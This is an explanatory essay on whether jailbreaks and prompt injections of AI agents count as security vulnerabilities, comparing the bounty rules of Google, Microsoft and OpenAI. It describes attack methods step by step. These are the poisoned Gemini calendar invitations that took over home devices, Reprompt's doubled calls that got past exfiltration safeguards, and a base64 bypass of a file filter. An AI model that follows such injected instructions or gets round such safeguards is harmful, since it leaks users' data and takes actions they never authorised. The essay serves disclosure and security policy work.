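# Should a jailbreak of an AI agent count as a security vulnerability? Judging by impact or by mechanism

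## Jailbreaks, agents and the two ways of judging them

A jailbreak, also called a refusal bypass, is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it, or set it up, to refuse. The simplest kind is a typed question that gets a chatbot to provide a forbidden recipe. Jailbreaks also work on AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them send mail, run code, change files or operate devices. A jailbroken agent can therefore take actions as well as produce text.

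A security vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm the people or data that depend on it. Software companies have routines for handling vulnerabilities. Outsiders report the weakness, the company rates and fixes it, and the public eventually hears about it. Companies and researchers disagree over whether to handle a jailbreak of an agent this way or as a flaw in the model's safety training that needs some other treatment. One camp judges a jailbreak by what the attacker can now do with the agent's tools (its impact), and the other by how the failure comes about (its mechanism).

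### Refusals and jailbreaks

A model declines requests because its developer trained it to. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers also train on principles and feedback that a model writes, and they run automated searches for unsafe behaviour. According to the paper, these methods improve behaviour substantially but leave gaps, and a more capable model is not necessarily safer. A company that builds an application on the model can add rules in the system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Prompt injection* (2025) that many of the safety features in chat applications are in the system prompt.

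*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) illustrates a jailbreak with the question "How to rob a bank?", which a safety-trained model refuses to answer. The attacker keeps the aim and changes the wording until the model answers. In the paper's notation, the original prompt *x* yields a safe output *y*, and the altered prompt *x′* yields an unsafe output *y′*. A "black-box" attack requires no special access, because the attacker only sends prompts and reads the replies. The same program with the same settings produces both outputs, which makes it hard to identify the part that failed.

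When the only result is text or images that the model should have refused to produce, the attack is a content jailbreak.

### What tools change

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop. It breaks the user's goal into smaller tasks, looks things up, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A harmful request can take effect during that loop, before the agent replies. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, therefore treat the safety of the agent separately from the safety of its final reply.

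They also measured the difference by running nine attacks against two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with various defences switched on. They recorded unsafe behaviour in planning, memory and tool use as well as in the closing message. Some defences made the closing message safe while the steps before it stayed unsafe. Commercial agents mostly run on much larger models, so the rates may not carry over, but the reasoning does, because an agent can politely refuse at the end after it has already sent the mail.

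### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to redirect it. The injection is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when they arrive in third-party content such as an email, a web page or a document. An agent that reads mail is exposed to indirect injection because emails from strangers may contain instructions.

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input as code. In his toy example, a translation app's developer instructs the model to translate whatever follows into French, but the user types a demand for a pirate poem in Spanish, and the model writes the poem. This is harmless, but if a personal assistant that reads and sends mail has the same weakness, a stranger can send it a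 message that makes it forward private files.

The weakness arises because a model reads instructions and data as one run of text. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides this input into a system prompt, a user message and data, which includes retrieved documents, tool results and web pages. The model should obey the system prompt and the user and treat the data only as material. But no hard barrier separates instructions from data, so the model settles conflicts between them by habits it learned in training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls the outcome a confused deputy problem, an old security term for a program that misuses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

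Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and its goal, obtaining something the model learned to refuse. They define an injection by its mechanism, which is overriding the instructions of an application or a user. Coaxing napalm instructions out of a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, since there was nothing to override. If someone gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor, that is an injection, even though it leaves safety training untouched.

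The attacker's position usually differs too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the person who jailbreaks a model is typically its own user, whereas an indirect injection comes from outside and can lead to stolen data or unauthorized actions. A logged-in user can attempt either a jailbreak or a direct injection, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the task is permissible. Getting a mail agent to drop the signature that the employer's instructions require is a direct injection, because the task itself remains permissible. Getting it to write threats is a jailbreak, because the agent shouldn't do that for anyone.

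The categories overlap in practice, because an injected email can carry a request that the agent should refuse from anybody. Definitions also differ. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent. According to Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts jailbreaking under prompt injection in its 2025 list for language models. A rule based on the word "jailbreak" will therefore cover different attacks depending on who applies it.

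### What a vulnerability is, and what follows from the label

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps the public list of known vulnerabilities and gives each one a CVE identifier. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". They also define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". NIST, the US standards agency, likewise lists some definitions based on confidentiality, integrity and availability and others based on security policy.

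Confidentiality fails when a stranger reads your mail. Integrity fails when someone alters the account number on an invoice in your outbox, and availability fails when an attacker crashes the mail server so you cannot open your mailbox.

A person might meet one half of the definition but not the other, by breaking a policy without harming anyone's data. The CVE Program excludes most such cases with a further rule that conditions that lead to no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. But its examples of security impact are an increase in an attacker's access, a decrease in availability, "or another violation of security policy", so whether a jailbreak counts depends largely on whether a refusal rule is a security policy. A rule that a mail agent must not take orders from strangers looks like a security policy, while a rule against writing recipes for explosives looks more like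 a rule about content, and the definition does not settle the matter. People also dispute whether a bare model, as opposed to a product built on it, should receive CVE identifiers at all.

Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability affects the person who finds it. A vulnerability disclosure program is a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports that qualify. OpenAI's, launched in April 2023, offered $200 to $6,500 per flaw, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first, and the vendor gets time to repair the product before the public learns of the flaw. The procedure also helps finders show good faith and avoid legal trouble. Someone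 whose report falls outside these programs may get no payment, no deadline for a repair and no public notice.

Unwanted behaviour that does not qualify as a security vulnerability may still be a safety flaw. A safety flaw is model behaviour that breaks a policy on harm, whether or not it gives anyone access they lack. Cattell and colleagues use "flaw" more broadly, for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope, and they want a separate disclosure process for such flaws.

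### The impact criterion and the mechanism criterion

Under the impact criterion, a bypass is a vulnerability if it lets an attacker cause a security harm, however the bypass works. People who apply it also hold that a bypass is not a vulnerability if it doesn't allow such harm. Google's bounty program comes close to this rule, since it pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data but not for jailbreaks. The reasoning suits agents well, because the same sentence can produce a joke in a translation app but lead to theft in a mail assistant. Willison makes this point about prompt injection, where the damage depends entirely on what the application can do.

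The mechanism criterion classifies failures by how they arise. Under it, a model's failure to resist a persuasive prompt is in a different class from a server's failure to check a password, even if the attacker gets the same file. People use this criterion for two opposite purposes.

Judging by mechanism can exclude jailbreaks on the grounds that there is nothing definite to repair. OpenAI's 2023 program turned away reports about model safety because such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted by TechTarget. Cattell and colleagues explain that a programmer can correct a coding error, but a fault in a model may require retraining, a new architecture or a narrower purpose, and that a model has no clear line between an exploited state and a normal one. An older CVE definition, still displayed on the *Vulnerabilities* page of the US National Vulnerability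 Database, reflects the same view. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" whose remedy typically involves coding changes.

The current CVE rules weaken that argument. The definition of a vulnerability no longer refers to code, and the CVE Program tells the organizations that issue identifiers to assign them whether or not a fix exists. It also accepts that a secure product can become vulnerable without a coding mistake, for instance when faster computers make an old encryption method breakable. Difficulty of repair is a good reason for a company to send reports to its model researchers, but a much weaker reason to say that no vulnerability exists.

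The same rules contain a better ground for exclusion. Getting past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count as a vulnerability, just as each new virus that a scanner misses is not a flaw in the scanner. Refusal training resembles such a technique. But the rule makes an exception for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective", and the evidence on effectiveness is unfavourable to vendors. Willison describes an October 2025 paper in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adjusting their attacks until they got through. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of those defences had let through almost no attacks in their originally reported results.

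The mechanism criterion can be used to count a jailbreak as a vulnerability because someone has made the model comply with a request the vendor said it would refuse. On this view, defeating the safeguard is itself the flaw, whatever follows from it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes notes on vulnerabilities, has written about jailbreaks in these terms. Its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) calls a method for getting illicit or dangerous content out of ChatGPT a "jailbreak vulnerability". Three months later the center issued *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), on methods that worked across several companies' services. The outcome in both notes is content that the model should have withheld, with no stolen data and no broken service.

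In conventional security, if a manufacturer promises that a device will erase its data after a number of failed logins and a thief can get around that protection, the CVE Program says this should be considered a vulnerability. The same rule is hard to apply to models because they can fail in so many more ways. A login counter has only a few ways to fail, but a refusal might be bypassed by any rephrasing of the request, and on the inclusive view every phrasing that works is a candidate for a report.

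### One bypass in three settings

Suppose someone finds a form of words that gets a certain model past its refusals. The model runs in three products:

- **The chatbot.** The user gets it to write text that it should refuse to write.
- **The user's own agent.** The user gets their own mail agent to send messages that it should refuse to send.
- **The hijacked agent.** An incoming email makes another person's agent forward that person's mail to the attacker, although its developer set it up to refuse orders that arrive by email.

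| Setting | Impact criterion | Mechanism, used to exclude | Mechanism, used to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | Safety flaw | Safety flaw | Vulnerability |
| The user's own agent | Usually a safety flaw | Safety flaw | Vulnerability |
| The hijacked agent | Vulnerability | Safety flaw, if applied strictly | Vulnerability |

An attacker who jailbreaks a chatbot gets only text, so nobody's mail leaks and the service keeps running. The text might help with a crime, but Willison argued in March 2024 that determined criminals have plenty of other sources. His argument holds only as long as the model's help is no better than those sources. If the text is working code for breaking into other people's computers, a security harm may well follow. People who judge by impact then have to decide whether harm to somebody else's product counts.

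The hardest case to classify is a user who jailbreaks their own agent. The user can already send anything they like from their own account, so the jailbreak saves effort but gives them no new access. Recipients of threats or fraudulent invoices may be badly harmed, but the mail system has done what the account's owner told it to. The answer is different when the agent has more authority than the user. An employee who persuades a company's agent to send email from the finance director's address gains new access, so the jailbreak is a vulnerability by the impact criterion.

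In the hijacked-agent case, the victim loses confidentiality and did nothing to invite the attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a real example, EchoLeak, which drew data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim and has a CVE identifier. A strict exclusion by mechanism would still class this as a safety flaw, because every access check worked and the agent had permission to read and forward the mail. OpenAI's 2023 rules avoided that result by making an exception for model behaviour with a directly verifiable security impact, in effect judging by impact the cases they had excluded by mechanism. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty that accepts hijacked agents and other abuse risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", so a finder can report a hijack there without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability.

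## Google's bounty program: payment for rogue actions, none for jailbreaks

Google pays outsiders up to $20,000, before bonuses, for showing that a stranger can make one of its AI agents act against the person using it, but nothing for a jailbreak that only gets forbidden text out of the same model. The rules mostly follow the impact criterion, but some of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks concern mechanism, and those reasons fit agents less well than chatbots.

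### Abuse risks and the 2023 criteria

Google paid for reports outside the usual definition of a vulnerability long before it had a chatbot. In *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse*, Brown and Henson (2018) wrote that Google had for two years given some rewards for techniques that bypassed its abuse, fraud and spam systems. Google formally invited such reports in August 2018, although the techniques were "not strictly security vulnerabilities".

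Google calls this kind of problem an abuse risk, which *What is an abuse risk?* defines as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Its example is a social app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can use it to build a large database of targets. The feature works as intended, so there is no loophole to close, and the remedy is a quota. Google sorts incoming reports into security vulnerabilities, significant abuse risks and non-issues. To count as a significant abuse risk, an attack must work at scale or have privacy consequences. A report with no clear victim, where the attack changes only the attacker's own experience, most likely won't qualify.

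A refusal that people can talk their way around fits the first part of this definition fairly well, because the model's ability to write is a feature and the guardrails around it are too weak. Google could therefore have accepted jailbreaks as abuse risks without calling them vulnerabilities, but its requirement that there be a victim excludes most of them.

Google (2023) published similar criteria for AI products in October 2023. Prompt injections qualified if the victim could not see them and they changed the victim's account or assets. Injections into tools also qualified if the tool's response was used in decisions that directly affected victims. Jailbreaks "in your own session", hallucinations and factual errors were out of scope. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* included the same list and offered $100 to $13,337 per report, depending on how likely the attack was and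 how much harm it could do.

Two other entries in the 2023 list show how far Google was judging by impact. It would pay someone who could reliably fool a model that served as a security control, but not someone whose misclassification led to no feasible harm, even though a crafted input fools the model in both cases. The list also excluded harmful uses that other tools already allowed, such as getting an answer that was already online. That is a test of capability gain, meaning how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow. But the entry on jailbreaks made no exception for answers that were not available elsewhere, so a jailbreak with a large capability gain was still out of scope, which is hard to justify by impact alone.

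### The separate AI program of October 2025

Google announced a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025, in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). By then it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. The new program took over the AI issues from the abuse program and put security and abuse rewards under one set of rules.

A report belongs in the program if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Mechanism thus decides which program receives the report, and the effect of the attack decides what it earns. There are eight categories, two for security and six for abuse:

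| Category | Type | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Security | Changing a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Security | Leaking sensitive information without the user's approval |
| Phishing enablement | Abuse | Planting persistent web code that other users see on a Google-branded site, with no warning that a user supplied it |
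| Model theft | Abuse | Extracting a model's parameters |
| Context manipulation | Abuse | Persistently altering a victim's AI environment |
| Access control bypass | Abuse | Getting data out of resources that should be closed to the attacker |
| Unauthorized use | Abuse | Enabling server-side features without permission |
| Denial of service | Abuse | Persistently stopping the service from working |

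The reward also depends on the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three tiers. The flagship tier covers the Gemini apps and the AI features in Search and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Calendar. The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, AI features in less central Workspace applications, and AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. The third tier covers most other AI integrations.

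Google pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product. For sensitive data exfiltration, it pays up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in the third tier. It pays much less for the abuse categories. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for phishing enablement, model theft and context manipulation, and lower amounts for access control bypass. Multipliers for novelty and report quality can raise a single payment to $30,000.

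One of Google's examples for the top categories, quoted in Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, is an indirect prompt injection that causes Google Home to unlock a door. Another is an injection that makes the assistant summarize all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) uses "rogue action" more broadly than the bounty program does. It applies the term to any unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour by an agent, including a mistake such as emailing the wrong person named Mike. The bounty category requires an attack, a victim and a security impact. Both uses tie the seriousness of the action to the agent's powers, and Díaz and colleagues write that the potential impact of a rogue action grows directly with the agent's capabilities and tool access.

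The 2025 rules also changed how Google labels hijacked agents. Google used to treat an injection that altered a victim's account as abuse, in the same program as fake reviews on Google Maps. Such an injection now falls in the most highly paid security category, although the model fails in the same way as before. Access control bypass is classed as an abuse issue. A strict mechanism criterion would reverse this order, since the failed access check would be the clearer vulnerability. The order makes sense if issues are judged by impact, because a bypass that exposed sensitive data would presumably earn the higher reward for exfiltration.

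Google staff still described the program in these terms in August 2026. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo at the DEF CON security conference, listed data exfiltration and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection" among the issues the program covers. Google revised other bounty programs during 2026. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Google had overhauled the Android and Chrome programs. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that in October Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program.

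Google paid $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, of which only about $890,000 went to AI vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *Google*.

### Which prompt injections are excluded

Press reports conflict on what the program excludes. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all outside the program, but OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* described Google as offering money for all three.

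Google's rules exclude *direct* prompt injection, where the user types the instructions, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, and treat all three as content issues. Google does pay for indirect injection when it produces one of the effects in the table, and Google's door and email examples both depend on it. An indirect injection that makes Gemini end every answer with a joke would still earn nothing, because it does no harm.

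Google does not pay for reports of content issues, but people can submit them through the feedback function in each of its AI products. Kotsovinos and Flynn describe this as the right channel because it records details such as the model version and the user's context.

### The poisoned calendar invitations

Google's example of the unlocked door closely resembles an attack that its security staff had already dealt with. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini through its web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and devices. The attacker needs neither access to the model nor special equipment, and just sends the victim an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, an invitation can appear in the calendar without the victim accepting it.

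Gemini's design included a defence against this sort of thing. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and calls on separate agents for the calendar, email, smart home and so on. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, so a hijacked calendar agent should have no way to reach the windows. The researchers got around this in steps:

1. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent reads the invitation and passes its title to the orchestrator with the rest of the list.
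2. The title contains markers suggesting that the list of events has ended. It goes on to claim that the user wants Gemini to act as a Google Home agent and to wait for a keyword.
3. The victim types "thanks". The orchestrator takes this as the cue, calls the Google Home agent and opens the window.

The same method switched on a boiler and the lights. Other invitations deleted a calendar event, started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim, or opened a web page that revealed the victim's rough location. One pair of invitations sent the titles of six meetings to a website the researchers controlled.

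Nassi and colleagues list 14 attack scenarios, but not all of them are new demonstrations. For disinformation, they rely on another researcher's earlier work, and the phishing and computer-worm scenarios extend attacks they did carry out.

The researchers then rated each scenario with a method adapted from car security. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, and an average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Most of the attacks scored 3 for equipment, preparation time and window of opportunity, and 2 for expertise, prior knowledge and user interaction. Their average is 2.5, just above that threshold. The impact score is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy consequences. A grid combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating, which was high or worse for 10 of the 14 scenarios (71%, although the paper says 73%). These ratings are the researchers' judgements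 of how hard and how harmful each attack would be, not success rates over repeated trials.

The researchers reported the attacks through Google's bounty program on February 22, 2025, and agreed to give the company 90 days. Google's formal response called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on live products. The company still acted on the report by adding confirmations for risky operations such as device control, improving its handling of suspicious links, and strengthening its classifiers for malicious instructions. It then reran the original prompts and many variations.

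Nassi and colleagues estimate that their proposed defences would cut every risk to medium or below, assuming an attacker would then need expert skills, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. The new likelihood score is 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 cut-off for "unlikely". A slightly less optimistic assumption about the attacker would change the category. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues succeeded against published defences, which is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

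The study bears on the dispute because the failure looks so much like persuasion. The Zoom attack uses an invitation title stating that Gemini is now "an important hyperlink opening agent" and that this is not roleplay. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes this step as privilege escalation, the standard security term for gaining powers one should not have, by social engineering, the ordinary term for conning a person. Anyone who excludes persuaded models from the class of vulnerabilities would have to exclude this attack too, despite its real-world effects.

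Most of these attacks may not have been jailbreaks in the narrow sense. Gemini should open the window when its owner asks, but here it acted on someone else's request.

The exception is a scenario in which Google Assistant read abuse aloud, including a false medical diagnosis and a wish that the listener would die. A stranger used the victim's session to produce content that the assistant should have withheld, so Google's phrase "your own session" does not describe the attack. The attack altered no account and stole no data, so it does not obviously fit any of the eight categories either.

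### Google's reasons, applied to agents

One of several reasons Google has given for not paying for jailbreaks is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is an argument from impact, and it is a fairly good one for a chatbot, since the person who sees the forbidden text is the person who worked to get it. But when the session has tools, a jailbreak can affect people outside it. For example, a user who jailbreaks a mail agent can send threats to a hundred people. Google could answer that the user was able to send the threats anyway, but that is a different argument, based on capability gain rather than on whether the effects stay within the session.

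Google also argues that complete mitigation of jailbreaks may be infeasible. This is an argument from mechanism, and it applies equally to the attacks that Google pays for, since Díaz and colleagues write that models cannot yet offer sufficiently robust guarantees against prompt injection. If infeasibility were enough to exclude a report, Google would also have to exclude the $20,000 category.

A better version of the argument is that engineers have more ways to block a rogue action than a content jailbreak. Google cannot make Gemini immune to poisoned invitations, but it can require the user's confirmation before Gemini opens a window. Engineers can build and test that check in the ordinary software around the model. A content jailbreak offers fewer places to intervene because the text itself is the harm, although an output filter can help. A user jailbreaking their own agent falls between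 these cases. A confirmation request protects a victim whose agent has been hijacked, but it doesn't stop a user who jailbroke the agent on purpose, since that user will click "yes". Stopping that user requires limits on what the agent can do at all, and a bug report could usefully show where those limits are missing.

The remaining reason is that fixing content issues depends on trends across many reports, so paying for single ones makes little sense. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that the safety teams use feedback to diagnose the model's behaviour and carry out long-term, model-wide training. This reason, too, concerns how a failure arises and how a company repairs it. It is persuasive for everyday jailbreaks, because if a thousand people each found a slightly different wording, the company would gain very little by paying them all.

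This argument is weaker for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden requests. One such report may be worth more than a large amount of feedback. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes a competing program in May 2025 that offered up to $25,000 for each new universal jailbreak that could draw out dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The program was open for only about a week, so it is little evidence of whether a permanent one would work, but it does show that a company can define a jailbreak narrowly enough to offer a bounty for it.

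The argument from trends is even weaker for agents with tools, because their actions leave records. A reviewer can check whether the agent sent the message or deleted the file and, without comparing thousands of conversations, decide whether that action should have been possible.

### The three settings under Google's rules

The simplest case is a chatbot jailbroken into producing forbidden text. Google pays nothing for this, however harmful the text is, and directs the finder to the feedback function.

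If an incoming email hijacks Gemini and makes it forward the victim's private mail, Google classes this as sensitive data exfiltration from a flagship product and pays up to $15,000. If the email makes Gemini change the victim's account or data in a way that harms security, Google classes it as a rogue action and pays up to $20,000. SecurityWeek quotes Google as promising that a report that fits more than one category will receive the highest reward available across the security and abuse tables. The finder does not have to show that any conventional access check failed.

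A user who jailbreaks their own mail agent will usually get nothing, because Google classes both jailbreaks and direct injections as content issues.

The rules are less clear if the employee who sends mail as the finance director does it through a Gemini-based agent. The method is a direct injection or a jailbreak, which Google excludes, but the effect is an action on another person's account, which Google rewards. The report probably qualifies, because Google's stated reason for the exclusion is that such issues concern content, and a fraudulent message from the director's account is more than content. However, a finder could not count on a reward, and Google has turned down reports of harmful actions by its own coding agent.

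## Microsoft and OpenAI: separate tracks for security and safety reports

Microsoft and OpenAI both separate reports about AI security from reports about harmful AI behaviour, but they divide them differently. When a stranger uses an email to take over someone's agent and steal their files, Microsoft calls it a security vulnerability, while OpenAI lists it under a safety program with lower rewards. Neither company pays the public for ordinary jailbreaks.

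### How Microsoft rates prompt injection

Microsoft rates vulnerabilities as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, using published criteria that it calls its bug bar. It extended the bug bar to AI in August 2023, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. That version used the term "command injection" for inserting instructions that make a model depart from its intended behaviour. To count, the inserted text had to change the model's behaviour substantially, for instance by making it do a completely different task. Attacks that affected only the attacker were out of scope.

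In its current classification, Microsoft calls the attack prompt injection and includes a specific security impact in the definition. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to do something first, such as click a link. Staff can also consider how easy the attack is.

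The same two ratings apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker subtly alters a valid input, such as an image, so that a model misreads it. Manipulating a language model with words is technically very different from altering an image so that a classifier mislabels it, but Microsoft judges both by impact and gives them the same severity if the victim loses the same data.

For attacks that extract information from a model, severity depends on how sensitive the information is. Reconstructing training records is rated Important if they are confidential and Low if they are public. Copying a model whose weights are highly confidential is rated Critical.

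In 2023, Microsoft listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on the prompt's sensitivity. It now says that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability, although extracting another user's confidential messages is still rated Important. According to the security company TecnetOne, OWASP holds that exposure of the prompt is not a vulnerability in itself but becomes a real risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or enforces security rules. Microsoft makes no such exception, though a password leaked this way could presumably still count as a vulnerability because of the access it gives.

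### Content issues have no severity

Microsoft lists harmful output separately as content-related issues, such as hate speech, election misinformation, self-harm and weapons. It classes each of these reports as in scope or out of scope for investigation and gives it no severity rating. Whether a report is in scope depends partly on how detailed the model's answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere.

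Two of the categories cover only content that adds to what people can already do. Content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons must include information that the public cannot readily get. Content for "malicious uses" must significantly reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm. A jailbreak that gets a new weapons recipe from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, could therefore be in scope, but one that gets only information found in an encyclopedia probably would not be.

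Microsoft lets finders send most content reports through the same portal as security reports, by selecting "AI derived harm" as the impact, while Google directs finders to its products' feedback functions. But Microsoft has no published way to rank a weapons recipe above a string of swear words, because it only divides content issues into in scope and out of scope, and "inappropriate language" is also on the list. The lack of a rating also affects payment, because a bounty requires a severity of at least Moderate.

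### What the Copilot bounty pays for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot. It excludes content issues, leaks of the system prompt, cases where the model only appears to run code, and prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

Microsoft's severity ratings depend on impact, but its payments depend partly on mechanism. A Critical flaw can earn up to $30,000 if the attacker injects code into ordinary software, but only up to $8,000 if the attacker manipulates the model's response, the category that includes prompt injection, even though the victim may lose the same files. When a report fits several types, Microsoft pays the highest applicable award, so a prompt injection that leaks data might qualify as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000. Microsoft can also choose to pay more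 than these amounts.

Microsoft also excludes vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models and asks people to report them directly to OpenAI, whose public bounty does not accept jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak in an OpenAI model through Copilot can still file a content report with Microsoft, but neither company's public program will normally pay for it.

### The dispute over Copilot in early 2026

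In January 2026 these rules led to a public argument. The security engineer John Russell wrote that he had found four security issues in Copilot and that Microsoft had closed his reports. Microsoft told him that the issues "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026).

According to TecnetOne, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to make Copilot reveal its system prompt. He got past its file-type restrictions by converting a forbidden file to base64, a way of writing any file as plain text, and rebuilding it inside the session. He also ran commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

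Some experts defended Microsoft, arguing that language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, so such behaviour is a known limitation of the technology. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, so the problem lay in Microsoft's validation and controls.

Russell's comparison is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be done, although it doesn't show that Claude would also have refused reworded versions. But it doesn't address Microsoft's reasons for closing the reports, which concerned the attacks' impact rather than whether they could be prevented. Microsoft said that Russell's attacks had crossed no security boundary and affected only the user's own session, with no unauthorized access to data and no gain in privileges.

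The file upload is Russell's best case for calling an issue a vulnerability because of its mechanism. A filter on file types is a definite rule, and he got around it without persuading the model of anything. Whether the bypass matters depends on what the filter is for. If Microsoft blocks certain files because Copilot handles them badly, a user who uploads one anyway harms nobody. If the filter keeps dangerous files away from systems shared with other customers, bypassing it weakens their protection, even if the first demonstration affects only the person who ran it.

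A flaw that Microsoft patched on January 13, 2026, shows how much it matters under the company's rules whether an attack has a victim. In the attack, called Reprompt, the victim clicked a link to Copilot, which ran a prompt contained in the link. Microsoft's safeguards against prompts that sent data to outside servers stopped only the first request, so the attackers' prompt told Copilot to make every function call twice, and the second call went through. The attackers' server could then send Copilot more questions about the victim's files, location and plans, even after the victim closed the browser tab. Reprompt relied on persuading the model at least as much as anything Russell did, but it took someone else's data.

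The same contrast applies to running commands in a sandbox, an environment meant to contain whatever happens inside it. Russell ran commands in his own session, but the security company PromptArmor found a way for an attacker to run them in a victim's Copilot Cowork session and take emails from Outlook and files from SharePoint. Pressing the stop button did not help. Microsoft mitigated that flaw.

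On the reported facts, Microsoft applied its rules correctly to most of Russell's findings. The indirect injection is harder to judge because it suggests that an outsider's text can steer Copilot while someone else is using it. Leaking a system prompt does little harm, but an attacker might use the same method to give Copilot a more damaging instruction. Under Microsoft's rules, a report counts only if the finder demonstrates the damage. This keeps out speculative claims but also encourages people to build a complete attack before telling the company.

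### OpenAI's move from a form to a bounty

OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty excluded reports about model safety, so people who found a jailbreak could report it but could not expect payment. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI asked people to submit these reports through a separate form because investigating them took a great deal of specialist research.

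The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI launched on March 25, 2026, partly reversed that policy. It covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban, but the agentic risks matter most here. OpenAI lists three kinds of behaviour by agents:

- **Third-party hijacking.** An attacker's text reliably takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information.
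- **Disallowed actions at scale.** An OpenAI agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website, many times over.
- **Other harmful actions.** An OpenAI agent does something else that could cause "plausible and material harm".

The products include the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The program also accepts flaws involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that any "victim" must be a test account belonging to the researcher.

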